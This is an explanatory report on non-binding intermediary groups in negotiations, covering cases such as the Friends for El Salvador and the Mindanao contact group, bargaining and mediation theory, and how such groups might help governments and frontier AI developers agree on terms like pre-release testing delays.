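# Non-binding intermediary groups in negotiations between governments and frontier AI developers

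## What an intermediary group is and where the form came from

An intermediary group is a small set of outside actors, usually governments and sometimes civil-society organisations, that helps two parties negotiate. Its members carry messages, test ideas with each side and sit in on talks as witnesses, but they make no decisions. The form comes from peacemaking, mostly from talks between a government and an armed movement in the same country, and diplomats have used it since the late 1970s. Whether it could also help a government and an advanced AI developer reach terms is an open question. The classic case of such a group working is El Salvador.

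### The Friends of the Secretary-General for El Salvador

By the end of 1989, the government of El Salvador and the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), a guerrilla movement, had been at war for roughly a decade. The FMLN launched a large offensive that November, but it did not bring the government down. According to an opinion article in El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, many people, including the FMLN, concluded that the army could not beat the guerrillas, while some in the military concluded that it could. The article credits the UN official Álvaro de Soto with speaking to both sides through December and January until they agreed it was time to negotiate.

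In an interview for Yale-UN Oral History, *Alvaro de Soto* (1996), de Soto said the idea of a support group came up in one of those conversations, in Montreal in December 1989. He was talking with an FMLN delegation that was exploring what it would be like to have the UN Secretary-General as a mediator. They met in Montreal because the guerrillas could not get visas for the United States.

The visas were a small example of a wider worry about US influence. The United States backed the Salvadoran government and held a veto in the UN Security Council. In *Minilateral Mechanisms for Peacemaking in a Multipolar World*, a study for the International Peace Institute, Teresa Whitfield (2025) writes that the FMLN saw the Council as increasingly under US domination and doubted that the Secretary-General could act independently of it. In *Working with Groups of Friends*, a handbook for mediators, Whitfield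 (2010) points out that Cold War politics also limited what the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, could do so close to the United States. A group of friendly states supporting the UN mediator therefore suited both the guerrillas and the UN.

De Soto, Pérez de Cuéllar's personal representative, formed the group in 1990 with Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Venezuela as its members. The three Latin American states had already worked with Panama for peace in Central America, in what diplomats called the Contadora group. Spain joined because of its active diplomacy in Latin America and its ties to what is now the European Union. UN officials had nurtured the group with some care, though from outside it seemed to have grown by itself. De Soto knew the diplomats well before the group took shape.

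De Soto described himself as the "very authoritarian conductor" of a quintet. The four Friends grumbled about this but broadly appreciated his skill and discretion. He met their representatives regularly in their own capitals, in New York and in San Salvador, and drew on them sometimes individually and sometimes together. Mexico pressed the FMLN hardest. Representatives of the Friends also escorted FMLN leaders whenever they left rebel-held territory for talks abroad, and without that escort there might have been nobody to negotiate with. The United States, which was not yet in the group, put the heaviest pressure on the government once it had overcome its early scepticism about the talks.

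Preventing rival mediation was as important as the group's other work. A party to a conflict that dislikes what it hears from one mediator can go "forum shopping", taking its case to another in the hope of better terms. Outside states make this easy when they compete for the credit of making peace. In El Salvador, the states most likely to offer a rival forum were presumably those with a record of regional peace initiatives, and de Soto had recruited them to help him. Whitfield finds that the arrangement prevented both the competition and the forum shopping. In return, the members gained status in the process and a voice in Security Council business that most of them would otherwise have lacked.

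The parties reached a peace agreement in early 1992. The United States then joined the Friends in a "four plus one" format, and the group supported the agreement in El Salvador and managed the issue at the UN.

It is hard to say how much of the result the group caused. Many people saw it as a success, but that doesn't show that the talks would have failed without it. The Cold War was also ending in those years, which gave the outside powers their own reasons to want the conflict over. In her handbook, Whitfield cautions against assuming a causal link between groups of this kind and the outcome of a peace process. She thinks a group can help the conditions for peace emerge but cannot create them.

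### Who does what

The field uses these words loosely. In this report, a facilitator hosts the talks and relays messages, while a mediator does both and also proposes terms. Either can be a person, a state or an organisation, and in practice the roles can shift. Malaysia began as the facilitator of talks between the Philippine government and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front and later also took on a mediator's tasks, according to *Widening the Table* by Emma Leslie, who worked in that process for one of the non-governmental organisations involved.

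De Soto was a mediator, and the four states around him were a group of friends, meaning states that support a lead mediator and let the mediator coordinate them. In a contact group, interested states engage the parties jointly, often in their own name. Many contact groups consist of major powers with no mediator above them. The one on the former Yugoslavia (France, Germany, Italy, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) convened the warring parties for US-led talks in Dayton, Ohio, in November 1995. But some contact groups support a facilitator, and many of the larger ones in Africa have mainly coordinated outside help and raised money.

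A guarantor is a state that the parties invite to stay involved in the talks and support the process. Despite the name, it does not promise to enforce the result, and it does not decide the outcome. Colombia's government and the FARC, the guerrilla movement it had fought for decades, negotiated directly, without a mediator, but with support from guarantor states and a further set of "accompanying" states. Whitfield notes that the lack of a group of friends in that process was deliberate.

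Hybrid groups have both states and non-governmental organisations as formal members. Leslie describes the contact group for the Philippine talks, which dates from 2009, as the first such group. Mixed membership is attractive because non-governmental organisations can talk with movements that governments have banned, and only a state's representatives can get meetings with certain officials.

Whitfield's 2025 study sorts groups by function rather than by name. Some groups support a particular mediator or peace process, and others lead the diplomacy themselves. A third, looser set coordinates outside actors from a greater distance and may do little more than share information. She warns that labels such as "friends", "contact group", "troika" and "quad" are no guide to what a group does, how long it will last or whether it has any effect.

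Who leads the talks, and whether the members want a settlement more than they want one side to win, are better guides to a group's role than its name. Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States called themselves a Troika during the talks on southern Sudan that ended in 2005, but they acted as a group of friends, supplying expertise, money and political pressure in support of a Kenyan mediator, General Lazaro Sumbeiywo. In March 2011, President Nicolas Sarkozy of France gave the name "Friends of Libya" to a meeting of governments that favoured military intervention there, which he convened hours before he ordered the first air strikes.

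### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official, and the participants represent a government or the leadership of a movement and can make commitments on its behalf. Track 2 talks are unofficial. Academics, retired officials, clergy or staff of non-governmental organisations meet, usually in private, and nothing they say commits anyone. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join unofficial participants. The officials typically attend in a personal capacity, so that they can explore an idea and their government can still disown it.

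Track 2 work can be planned even though it is unofficial. The United States Institute of Peace's *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, another handbook for practitioners, lays out the work as a series of steps and gives advice on coordinating separate efforts at different points in a peace process.

An intermediary group can belong to any of these tracks. The Friends for El Salvador were governments that supported an official negotiation. The group that helped end the violence of ETA, the Basque separatist movement, consisted of individuals, none of them officials, because Spain would accept no formal international involvement. They helped build confidence that ETA could move away from violence. Leslie argues that the tracks have become more fluid, and that people who work on one now routinely take on roles that used to belong to another. Hybrid groups include members from more than one track.

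### What "non-binding" means in practice

Non-binding means that a group's work creates no legal duty. A party can reject any message, draft or recommendation, and it can leave. In her handbook, Whitfield treats even the mediator's leadership as subordinate to the positions of the parties, because they have to make the decisions and carry them out. She gives a group of friends an even more limited role, calling it an auxiliary device that serves a wider strategy for peace and cannot replace one.

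The parties can control procedural details such as who attends each session. The Philippine contact group, for example, could observe face-to-face talks only when the parties invited it and the facilitator agreed. A group's members need not attend the talks at all, and Whitfield advises mediators to keep them out at least some of the time to protect confidentiality and focus.

Controlling who joins the group is harder, because each party would like to fill it with its own allies. A group picked by one party has little to offer the other. Early in Guatemala's peace talks, President Jorge Serrano tried to put together a group of Friends himself, and diplomats from the UN and the states concerned had to reverse the plan before a more credible group could form. Governments often assume that other governments will take their side against insurgents, and Whitfield finds that most peace processes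 do lean towards the state.

A group with no authority can still apply a great deal of pressure. Whitfield's handbook includes, among the services a Friend can perform, telling a party what security or economic assistance it stands to lose if it does not move. Mexico had no legal power over the FMLN either. So "the parties keep control" means that the parties make the decisions, though they may make them under heavy pressure from the states helping them negotiate.

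The claim that these groups help without deciding is even weaker when major powers lead them. According to Whitfield, a contact group of big powers generally has to agree among its own members before a conflict can move towards a solution, and an outside mediator can do little about that. The parties may then have to wait for the outcome of a second negotiation that excludes them. For a group meant to help without deciding, El Salvador is a better model than Dayton, which shows what can go wrong.

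### From Namibia to more than thirty groups

Small groups of states have long managed other people's conflicts. Whitfield traces the tradition to the Treaty of Westphalia and, above all, to the concerts of great powers in nineteenth-century Europe. The modern contact group began with Namibia, which South Africa then ruled. Canada, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany formed the Western Contact Group in 1978 (a table in Whitfield's earlier handbook dates it to 1977) and worked with the "frontline" African states of Angola, Botswana, Mozambique, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

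An intermediary group can have a workable plan and still wait a decade for the parties and their backers to want it. The five Western governments drafted the plan that became the basis of the settlement, but Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed the accord that opened the way to Namibia's independence only ten years later, in 1988. By then Chester Crocker, a US assistant secretary of state, was leading the diplomacy. The main change in those years was that the Cold War powers had begun to look for ways out of the regional wars they had been fuelling.

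The Western Contact Group led the diplomacy itself, whereas the group in El Salvador worked for another mediator. This arrangement was new, and other mediators soon copied it. Guatemala's group had the four Salvadoran Friends plus Norway and the United States. Between 1992 and 1995, similar groups appeared for Haiti, Georgia, Tajikistan and Western Sahara. Whitfield counts friends, contact groups, core groups and similar bodies together, and finds four in 1990 and more than thirty by 2009.

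The count of thirty shows that governments liked the form, but it is much weaker evidence that the form worked. By the late 1990s the UN had lost much of its standing as a peacemaker, after Somalia, Rwanda and Srebrenica, and most of the later groups formed outside it. Many formed without a mediator's request, because states and regional organisations wanted to be included. Whitfield remarks in the handbook that states have little to lose in public by becoming a "Friend", since looking helpful can be worth almost as much to them as helping. The Friends of Angola grew to around twenty members before a UN adviser cut the number to eleven, whereas most successful groups of friends have had between four and six.

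Groups of friends have mostly appeared in conflicts between a state and one or more non-state parties, and mostly where no major power had an overriding interest in the outcome, which gives some indication of where they can work. Whitfield observes that when a conflict is at the top of their agenda, the major powers are unlikely to let an informal group backing someone else's mediator take the lead.

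### A government and an AI developer

The first half of that pattern fits AI fairly well, but the second half fits badly. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many kinds of work, from writing software to analysing documents. Such a company is a non-state party facing a state. But its home government, that of the country where it is based, may well be a major power with strong views about the outcome. Any other government that deals with the company is an outside government, in a quite different position.

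Governments negotiate with frontier AI developers because they want things that a law does not easily deliver. A government may want to use a developer's model, and the terms of use are set by contract. It may want its own experts to test a model before release, which is much easier with help from the engineers who built it. It may also want to know what the developer has learned from its internal tests, which is private information that the government cannot check. Legislation is also slow, and a developer can release a new model while a bill about the previous one is still in committee.

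Governments outside a developer's home country have a further difficulty. Their laws reach the developer mainly through its business on their territory, and it can respond by withholding a product there if it is willing to lose the revenue. Developers also need things from governments, such as contracts, permits for data centres and rules that do not change every year, so the two sides bargain.

Governments and AI developers do not bargain as equals. The government may also regulate the company, buy from it and write the next law that affects it, and it can use any of these roles against the company if the talks go badly. The FMLN also faced a hostile state, but it had an army and held territory, and the government could not eliminate it by passing a law. A company in dispute with its home government has lawyers, money and a product the government may want.

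As far as the public record shows, no intermediary group works between a government and a frontier developer, and nobody has published a detailed proposal for one.

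## How an intermediary without power can change a negotiation

### Why two parties miss a deal that both would accept

Two parties can fail to agree even when some agreement would leave both better off. The main reason is private information, which is what one party knows and the other cannot check. In bargaining, the most important private information is each party's limit, meaning the worst terms it would accept.

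In an invented example, a government and a developer are negotiating how long to delay the release of a new AI model so that the government can test it first. The government needs at least 4 weeks but says it needs 10. The developer would accept up to 6 weeks but says it can manage only 2. The talks look hopeless because the claims are 8 weeks apart, yet any delay from 4 to 6 weeks would suit both.

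Both sides have reason to exaggerate. If the government admitted that 4 weeks would be enough, the developer would offer only 4, and if the developer admitted that it could wait 6, the government would insist on 6. So each overstates its case and assumes that the other does too, without knowing by how much. Economists call such statements "cheap talk" because a party gives up nothing by making them, whether or not they are true. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) describes the same problem in international crises, where a state that would never fight has as much reason to threaten war as a state that would.

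Moving first is also risky. A government that proposes 6 weeks can't easily go back to 10, and the developer will treat 6 as the new starting point. If the offer leaks, legislators may call it weak. If a developer offers 6 weeks to one government, five others may ask for the same. Each side may therefore wait for the other to propose terms that both would gladly accept.

### What the intermediary does

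An intermediary usually begins by talking to each party separately and in confidence. Suppose, for now, that both are candid. The government admits it would accept 4 weeks and the developer admits it would accept 6, so the intermediary knows, as neither party does, that a deal is possible and roughly what its terms would be.

The intermediary has to be careful with what it knows about each party's limit. If it told the developer about the government's 4-week limit, the government would lose its bargaining room and stop confiding in it. Even a vague "keep talking, a deal is possible" would reveal to the developer, whose own limit is 6 weeks, that the government's limit is 6 or lower, well below the 10 it claims. A sensible intermediary therefore agrees with each party in advance on what it may repeat.

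An intermediary can often relay a side's reasons more safely than its numbers. For example, the developer may be worried about one competitor's launch date, and the government may need most of its time for one kind of test. Once each side knows this about the other, they may agree to start that test while the developer is still finishing the model, an option they would have missed while arguing over the number of weeks. The intermediary can also leave out any threats and insults that came with a message.

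The intermediary can suggest a number, such as 5 weeks, in a non-paper, an unsigned text that tests an idea without committing anyone to it. It then asks each side privately whether it could accept 5 weeks if the other side did, and announces the answers only if both say yes. If the government says yes and the developer says no, the developer never learns that the government was willing to accept. Neither party has made the first offer, because the figure came from the intermediary. Officials can also tell their minister that they accepted the intermediary's idea, which is easier than admitting that they gave in to the company.

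Members of the group may then attend the final session as witnesses, as in the Philippine talks. Although they can't enforce a promise, they can contradict a party that later denies making it. This matters most to a party that needs the witnesses' goodwill for something else.

### Why the bluffing does not stop

All of this assumes that the parties tell the intermediary the truth, but it isn't obvious why they would. Kydd points out that if a mediator believes what a party says, and the other side believes the mediator, the party has the same reason to bluff to the mediator as to the other side.

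Suppose the intermediary's rule is to propose the midpoint between the two limits that the parties report. These are the outcomes when each side either tells the truth or shades its limit by a week and a half:

| | Developer reports 6 weeks (true) | Developer reports 4½ weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **Government reports 4 weeks (true)** | 5 weeks | 4¼ weeks |
| **Government reports 5½ weeks** | 5¾ weeks | No deal |

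If the developer reports honestly, the government gains three-quarters of a week by shading its own report, and the developer can gain in the same way when the government is honest. But if both shade their reports, the reports no longer overlap, and the intermediary wrongly concludes that no deal is possible.

A cleverer rule would not remove the problem. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary procedure secures every deal worth making between a buyer and a seller bargaining over one object. In the testing example, the government corresponds to the seller, the developer to the buyer, and the weeks of delay to the price.

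The proof assumes that each party knows its own limit and treats the other's as a random draw from a known range, independent of its own. The two ranges overlap, and every value within them is possible. It also assumes that each extra unit of the price matters equally to a party, that either side may refuse to take part, and that no outsider puts money in. The result covers every conceivable procedure because of the revelation principle. Whatever the rules of a negotiation, a coordinator could reproduce its outcome by asking both parties for their true limits and then making the moves they would have made. So it is enough to prove that no procedure in which both parties report their true limits succeeds every time.

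For example, each side might believe that the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12 weeks. Under the midpoint rule, there is then an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) in which the government reports two-thirds of its true limit plus 3 weeks, and the developer reports two-thirds of its true limit plus 1 week. If the government actually needs at least 4 weeks and the developer would give up to 6, they report 5⅔ and 5. The talks fail because the government appears to need more time than the developer will give.

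In this equilibrium the parties reach a deal only when their true limits overlap by at least a quarter of the range, which is 3 weeks here. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other voluntary procedure produces larger total gains on average in this case. The parties miss about 44 per cent of the deals worth making, but because those deals have the least to gain, the parties still get about 84 per cent of the total benefit available. The theorem is a good reason not to promise that mediation will find every deal, but mediation can still be useful.

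An outsider could remove the loss by adding something of value. The smallest sufficient subsidy is ∫(1 − F₂(t))F₁(t)dt, where F₁(t) is the chance that the government's limit is below t weeks and 1 − F₂(t) is the chance that the developer's limit is above t. In this example the subsidy is worth 2 weeks, which is as much as the parties would gain on average if they made every worthwhile deal. A state might supply part of it by lending testing staff or computing power, but it would then be doing more than carrying messages.

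In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that each unit of the price matters equally. They found that a buyer and seller can then make every worthwhile trade, as long as their preferences don't respond too strongly to their private information.

The intermediary can also pick a figure before it hears any limits and ask only for a yes or a no. If both parties believe the figure is final, lying gains them nothing, because their answers can't change it. A figure of 5 weeks would work in the example, but it would fail if the limits were 5½ and 7, even though a deal would still be possible. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that, in the buyer-and-seller setting, this method loses at most half of the possible gains, provided that the median of the seller's limits is below the median of the buyer's.

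So the 5-week non-paper is immune to bluffing only if the intermediary would have proposed 5 weeks regardless of what the parties told it. An intermediary that uses what they say in confidence can propose terms closer to what both sides would accept, but it also gives them a reason to slant what they tell it.

### When advice works as well as orders

An intermediary group also has no power to enforce its proposals, but *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) argues that this need not make it less useful than an arbitrator.

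Their model has two parties in a dispute. In this example, the thing in dispute is worth 100, and a fight would reduce its value to 80. Each party has a 40 per cent chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and only the party itself knows which it is. Two equally matched parties can each expect 40 from a fight. A strong party can expect 60 from fighting a weak one, so it would reject an equal split of 50 if it knew its opponent was weak.

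An arbitrator's decisions bind the parties once they have agreed to take part, while a mediator can only recommend. Both hear the parties separately, and both want as few fights as possible. For these numbers, the formulas of Hörner and colleagues give the following best policies:

| What the parties report | Arbitrator | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Orders 50–50 | Recommends 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Orders 57.5 for the strong party | Recommends 60 for the strong party three times in four, otherwise 50–50 |
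| Both strong | Orders 50–50 in 37.5% of cases, otherwise gives up | Recommends 50–50 in 37.5% of cases, otherwise gives up |

Giving up leads to a fight, but the risk of that fight keeps weak parties honest. Against a weak opponent, a weak party that poses as strong gets 57.5 on average, compared with 50 if it tells the truth. Against a strong opponent it gets about 31 instead of 42.5, because it may end up in a fight that it will probably lose. Over both possibilities it can expect 47 whether it lies or tells the truth, so it gains nothing by lying.

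When a strong party faces a weak one, the arbitrator can impose 57.5 on the strong party, even if it would rather fight for 60. The mediator needs the strong party's consent, but can give it the same average by recommending 60 most of the time and an equal split of 50 the rest of the time. The strong party accepts the equal split because the mediator sometimes recommends it to pairs of strong parties too, so the party can't tell which kind of opponent it has. With these numbers, the opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong, so a fight would bring 60 or 40 with even odds, which averages the same 50 as the split.

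Either way, 10 per cent of disputes end in a fight. If the parties instead met once and truthfully told each other their strength, the figure would be about 13 per cent, and if they exchanged no information it would be at least 40 per cent.

This is why confidentiality is essential. A strong party that knew its opponent had admitted weakness would refuse the equal split, and a weak party that expected a leak would have less reason to admit anything. Diplomats call meeting each side separately "shuttle diplomacy", a practice that became popular after Henry Kissinger's trips around the Middle East in the early 1970s.

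The result depends on strong assumptions. The mediator must be neutral, have no information of its own, have nothing to offer or withhold, and be able to commit to quitting. Kydd had already objected to the last assumption in earlier models of the same type, because a real mediator who has just learned enough to prevent a conflict is unlikely to walk away and let it happen. Hörner and colleagues report evidence that mediators and parties often see the value of a commitment to quit, but they concede that without one a mediator may do no better than direct talks.

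Another limit is that the parties in this model are hiding their strength, so one party's secret affects what the other can expect from a fight. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay studied a model in which each side knows its own costs of war but not the other's, and they found that shuttle diplomacy had no advantage over direct talks. The testing example resembles theirs, because the government's 4 weeks and the developer's 6 are facts about each side's own needs. The first model's more hopeful result would fit better if the government were threatening to impose the delay in court and each side had private evidence about who would win.

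### Should the intermediary be neutral?

Kydd argues that impartiality is a handicap for one important mediation task, warning a party that its opponent won't back down, though many diplomats think a mediator has to be impartial to be useful. The mediator he describes has its own information, from research, contacts or an intelligence service, but struggles to get anyone to believe it.

After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell General Leopoldo Galtieri, Argentina's leader, that Britain would fight. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin visited the Serbian leader, Slobodan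 Milošević. The Russians told him to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd thinks the warning worked because Russia was on Serbia's side. He notes that another scholar disagrees, arguing that Russia was no longer aligned with Milošević and that the threat of invasion mattered little.

Kydd's model explains why a mediator who only wants peace is no more believable than Haig was. One party holds most of what is in dispute and must decide how much to concede without knowing whether its opponent would fight for more. In Kydd's numerical example, the mediator has evidence that the opponent probably won't fight. If the mediator reports this honestly, the first party concedes less, and the risk of conflict is 20 per cent. If the mediator lies and says the opponent is ready to fight, the first party concedes more, and the risk falls to about 3 per cent.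 A mediator who cares only about peace would tell this lie every time. The first party knows this, so it ignores even true warnings.

A mediator who shares the interests of the party it advises wants to avoid needless concessions as well as conflict, so it has a reason to tell the truth. Under Kydd's formulas, with the same numbers and with conflict equally harmful to both, this holds only if the mediator cares about the issue between 0.78 and about 1.4 times as much as the party does. Above that range, it would hide real dangers to stop the party from conceding.

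In the testing example, suppose the developer really will cancel its launch in the country if the delay goes past 6 weeks. The government is more likely to believe this from another government that also wants long tests than from an outsider who simply wants a deal.

Scholars have answered Kydd in several ways. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, accept that bias can make a mediator credible but add other sources of credibility. They argue, for instance, that a democratic government has more to lose by deceiving the parties, because its press is more likely to find out. Carnevale and Choi, in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, find from laboratory research that a mediator closer to one side can be effective, especially if it behaves even-handedly. The political scientist Isak Svensson argues that bias affects what goes into the agreement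 and whether it lasts. In his account, biased mediators make sure their own side's interests are covered, while impartial ones struggle to offer credible security guarantees.

Kydd's later model, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, reaches a different answer for a mediator trying to persuade each party that the other will cooperate. A mediator biased towards one side is ineffective at this, and so is one who cares only about cooperation. Parties can believe a mediator who cares about the issue but holds a moderate position on it, and a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of bias. The right degree of neutrality therefore depends on the message. A mediator friendly to the government can best tell it that the developer won't give way, but persuading it that the developer will keep its word takes a more moderate mediator.

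Data on past conflicts slightly favour Kydd's original argument. He cites Patrick Regan, who found that conflicts with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones. He also cites Christopher Gelpi, who found that in crises between 1918 and 1988, a party did worse when it was allied to the mediator. This fits the idea that biased mediators win concessions from their own side. But Kydd admits that many of Gelpi's mediators were great powers that may have been using threats and rewards, which is a different mechanism from the one he proposes. Biased and neutral mediators also take on different conflicts, a selection problem that Bernd Beber examined in a 2012 article on mediator bias.

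### What the statistics show about styles of mediation

Quantitative researchers usually sort mediation into three styles. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues, 2006) describes them as facilitation (helping the parties communicate), formulation (drafting possible agreements) and manipulation (changing the parties' incentives with sanctions or rewards). *International Mediation* (Zartman and Touval, 1985) divides mediation into three similar roles. Zartman and Touval studied eight cases, including the Western powers' work on Namibia, and found that mediators step in because they have their own interests in the conflict or its outcome.

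*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, 2006) is the best-known comparison of the styles. It uses International Crisis Behavior data from 1918 to 2001. Mediators worked on 30 per cent of the crises in that period, and on 46 per cent of those after 1989. Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the parties signed a formal agreement and on whether the crisis eased. Facilitation contributed most to a lasting reduction in tension. The paper recommends a balance of styles.

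A non-binding group without much leverage can facilitate talks and formulate proposals. These results suggest that it will get fewer signed agreements than a great power would, and perhaps a calmer relationship between the parties afterwards. Beardsley, in *Mediation Dilemma*, finds that relying on mediation raises the risk that conflict will return in the longer run, because outsiders can help the parties agree to concessions they can't sustain.

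Other studies find that mediation in general is associated with better outcomes. William Dixon's study of 640 disputes between states after the Second World War, which Kydd cites, linked mediation to less escalation and more peaceful settlement. Barbara Walter found that the parties to civil wars were 39 per cent more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than without one.

None of these figures comes from an experiment, and mediators are not spread evenly across conflicts. They may go where the parties are already close to agreeing, which would make mediation look more effective than it is, or to the hardest cases, after direct talks have failed, which would make it look less effective. Comparisons of mediation styles have a similar problem, because a great power is most likely to apply pressure in crises it cares about, which may differ from the rest in many ways. *Politics by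 Means Other than War* (Beardsley, 2006), a dissertation, devotes chapters to this problem. *Is There Method in the Madness of Mediation?* (Bercovitch and Gartner, 2006) likewise cautions that the effects of the mediator's identity and strategy are not straightforward. The data are also about crises between states and about civil wars, so they are a weak guide to talks between a government and a company.

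### From one mediator to a group

The formal models assume a single mediator with a single set of aims, but a group of governments and civil-society organisations has several members with different aims. The first problem this creates is confidentiality. If each of five members has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a secret, and they leak independently, the chance that all five keep it is only 77 per cent. A group can reduce this risk by having one member hear the parties' limits and pass on only what the others need to know. The other members then have to trust that person, much as the four Friends in El Salvador had to trust Álvaro de Soto.

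Unlike a single mediator, a group can have members on both sides of the same issue. This matters because, in Kydd's first model, a party believes bad news only from its own side. If a group includes one state that the government trusts and another that the developer trusts, each can deliver bad news to the party that trusts it. The United States played much the same part in El Salvador when it pressed the government it backed.

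That only works if the members agree on what is true. If the government's friend says the developer will walk away after 6 weeks, and another member says it will accept 8, the government will probably believe the more convenient figure. Members with different interests also have to bargain among themselves over what to propose, and they too have private information and reasons to bluff.

Quitting is also harder for a group than for a single mediator. In the model of Hörner and colleagues, a mediator's willingness to give up keeps the parties honest. If one member of a group gives up, another may carry on alone, hoping for the credit. A party that expects this has less to fear from bluffing. The members would therefore have to agree before the talks begin that if the group stops, none of them will continue alone.

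## The Mindanao contact group, 2009 to 2014: the first to join states and civil society

The contact group for Mindanao, a large island in the southern Philippines, consisted of four governments and four non-governmental organisations (NGOs). It supported talks between the Philippine government and a rebel movement, which Malaysia facilitated. The two sides signed a framework for peace in 2012 and a full agreement in 2014. It is hard to establish how much the group contributed to these agreements, partly because its own members wrote much of the evidence.

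### The deal that collapsed in 2008

Armed conflict broke out in the mainly Muslim parts of Mindanao in 1968. The first large rebel movement, the Moro National Liberation Front, accepted regional autonomy in a final agreement in 1996. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which had split from it years earlier, was unhappy with the terms and kept fighting. Its talks with the government began in 1997, but major violence interrupted them in 2000, 2003 and 2008, according to *Innovation in mediation support* (2013), a paper by Conciliation Resources, one of the four NGOs in the group.

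After each breakdown, the parties involved more outsiders. Malaysia became the facilitator in 2001 at the government's invitation. In 2004, an unarmed, Malaysian-led International Monitoring Team arrived to observe the ceasefire.

By August 2008 the two negotiating panels had finished a memorandum on "ancestral domain", the land that the Moros regard as historically theirs. It would have given the Muslim region more control over its own affairs. *Peace Negotiations in the Philippines* (2011), Claudia Hofmann's brief for the United States Institute of Peace, describes how the memorandum collapsed. The Philippine Supreme Court temporarily blocked the signing, then in October ruled it unconstitutional because the proposed self-governing body would have required amending the constitution. MILF forces attacked Christian communities in central Mindanao, and the army counterattacked. Some governments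 withdrew their ceasefire monitors.

The panels had found terms that both could accept, but the government then could not deliver them. The formal models of bargaining do not describe this kind of failure. No intermediary could have overruled the Supreme Court, but the process also lacked a way to keep the two sides in contact after such a shock, and a reason for the MILF to believe that a second agreement would fare better than the first.

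### What each side wanted from outsiders

In December 2008 the MILF's chairman, Al Haj Murad Ebrahim, set conditions for resuming talks, including an "international guarantee from states or association of nations". The MILF felt that the government had gone back on its word, and it wanted influential foreigners involved to make up for its own weakness. The government disliked having other states scrutinize what it considered a domestic matter.

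Conciliation Resources describes the mixed membership as a compromise between these two wishes. An NGO from London or Geneva provided the international presence the MILF wanted, but it had no army, UN vote or foreign policy, so the government in Manila had less to fear from it. The mixed group allowed the MILF to have eight foreign witnesses when the government had to accept only four foreign states.

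The Philippines claims Sabah, a Malaysian state on Borneo, and many people suspected that the dispute made Malaysia a biased facilitator. Steven Rood, who represented the Asia Foundation in the group, writes in *Philippines Conflict Provides Lessons for Achieving Future Peace in Complex Settings* (The Asia Foundation, 2012) that President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo's administration wanted more international involvement partly for this reason. If he is right, both sides had reasons to add outsiders, and they disagreed mainly about what kind to add and how much power to give them.

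### A two-page founding agreement

In July 2009 the parties agreed to work on a framework for a contact group of states and non-state organisations. On 15 September, in Kuala Lumpur, the heads of the two panels signed the *Framework Agreement on the Formation of the International Contact Group* (2009). Rafael Seguis signed for the government and Mohagher Iqbal for the MILF, with the Malaysian facilitator as witness. The agreement fills two pages and gives the group four functions, each with a condition attached:

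| Function | Condition |
|---|---|
| Attend and observe face-to-face talks | The parties invite the group and the facilitator agrees |
| Visit, exchange views and give advice | Discreetly, and in coordination with the parties and the facilitator |
| Bring in experts and other specialists | On specific issues, to support the parties |
| Meet to help resolve matters of substance | Either party asks, and the agenda is agreed |

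The last function was the most useful to the weaker side, because the MILF could call on the group without waiting for the government to want a meeting. The condition about the agenda limited this, though, since a party that wanted to avoid a subject could presumably decline to list it.

Murad had asked for a guarantee and did not get one. Hofmann writes that the parties intended the group to serve as a guarantor of the negotiations, but the agreement does not commit any member to act if a party breaks its word. Instead, the mandate includes a phrase about enabling the group to "exert proper leverage" on both parties, without defining "proper". The drafters also left out a budget, a chair, a voting rule and any procedure for replacing a member, and they let the group settle its own funding and internal rules.

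Two other clauses are in tension. One makes everything that members generate or exchange in their work "strictly privileged and confidential". The other requires the NGOs, together with local partner organisations, to act as a bridge between the talks and civil society in Mindanao. The NGOs therefore had to keep in close touch with people who badly wanted to know what was happening in the talks, but could tell them very little.

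The group had an effect before it first met. GMA News' *GRP, MILF sign pact to form international contact group* presented the September signing as a breakthrough that would help build the trust needed for talks to resume. In their *Joint Statement* of 2 December 2009, the panel heads announced that the group's formation "finally clears the way" for formal negotiations. They set the first round for 8 and 9 December, after a gap of about fifteen months.

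### Who joined and who stayed out

The parties chose the members in consultation with Malaysia. In the founding agreement, they had said they preferred countries from the European Union and the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, an association of mostly Muslim states. The first members, in December 2009, were Japan, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, along with the Asia Foundation, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, Conciliation Resources and Muhammadiyah, a large Indonesian Muslim organisation. Saudi Arabia joined later.

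Both panels told Conciliation Resources that they had broadly wanted Western and Muslim members, experience of Mindanao and recognised skill in working on conflicts. The government was reluctant to admit big powers or multilateral organisations, and the MILF was reluctant to admit countries that gave military aid to the Philippine army, such as the United States and Australia. Both objections applied to the United States. Whitfield adds that the UN, the European Union and the Islamic Conference also did not join as organisations, although under the founding agreement the group was to invite the European Union and the Islamic Conference to take part in its activities.

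Each side thus had something close to a veto, so neither feared the resulting group. This differs from a group in which each party has a powerful friend, as the Salvadoran government had in the United States. The arrangement probably made the group easier to accept, but it also left out the countries best placed to put heavy pressure on Manila.

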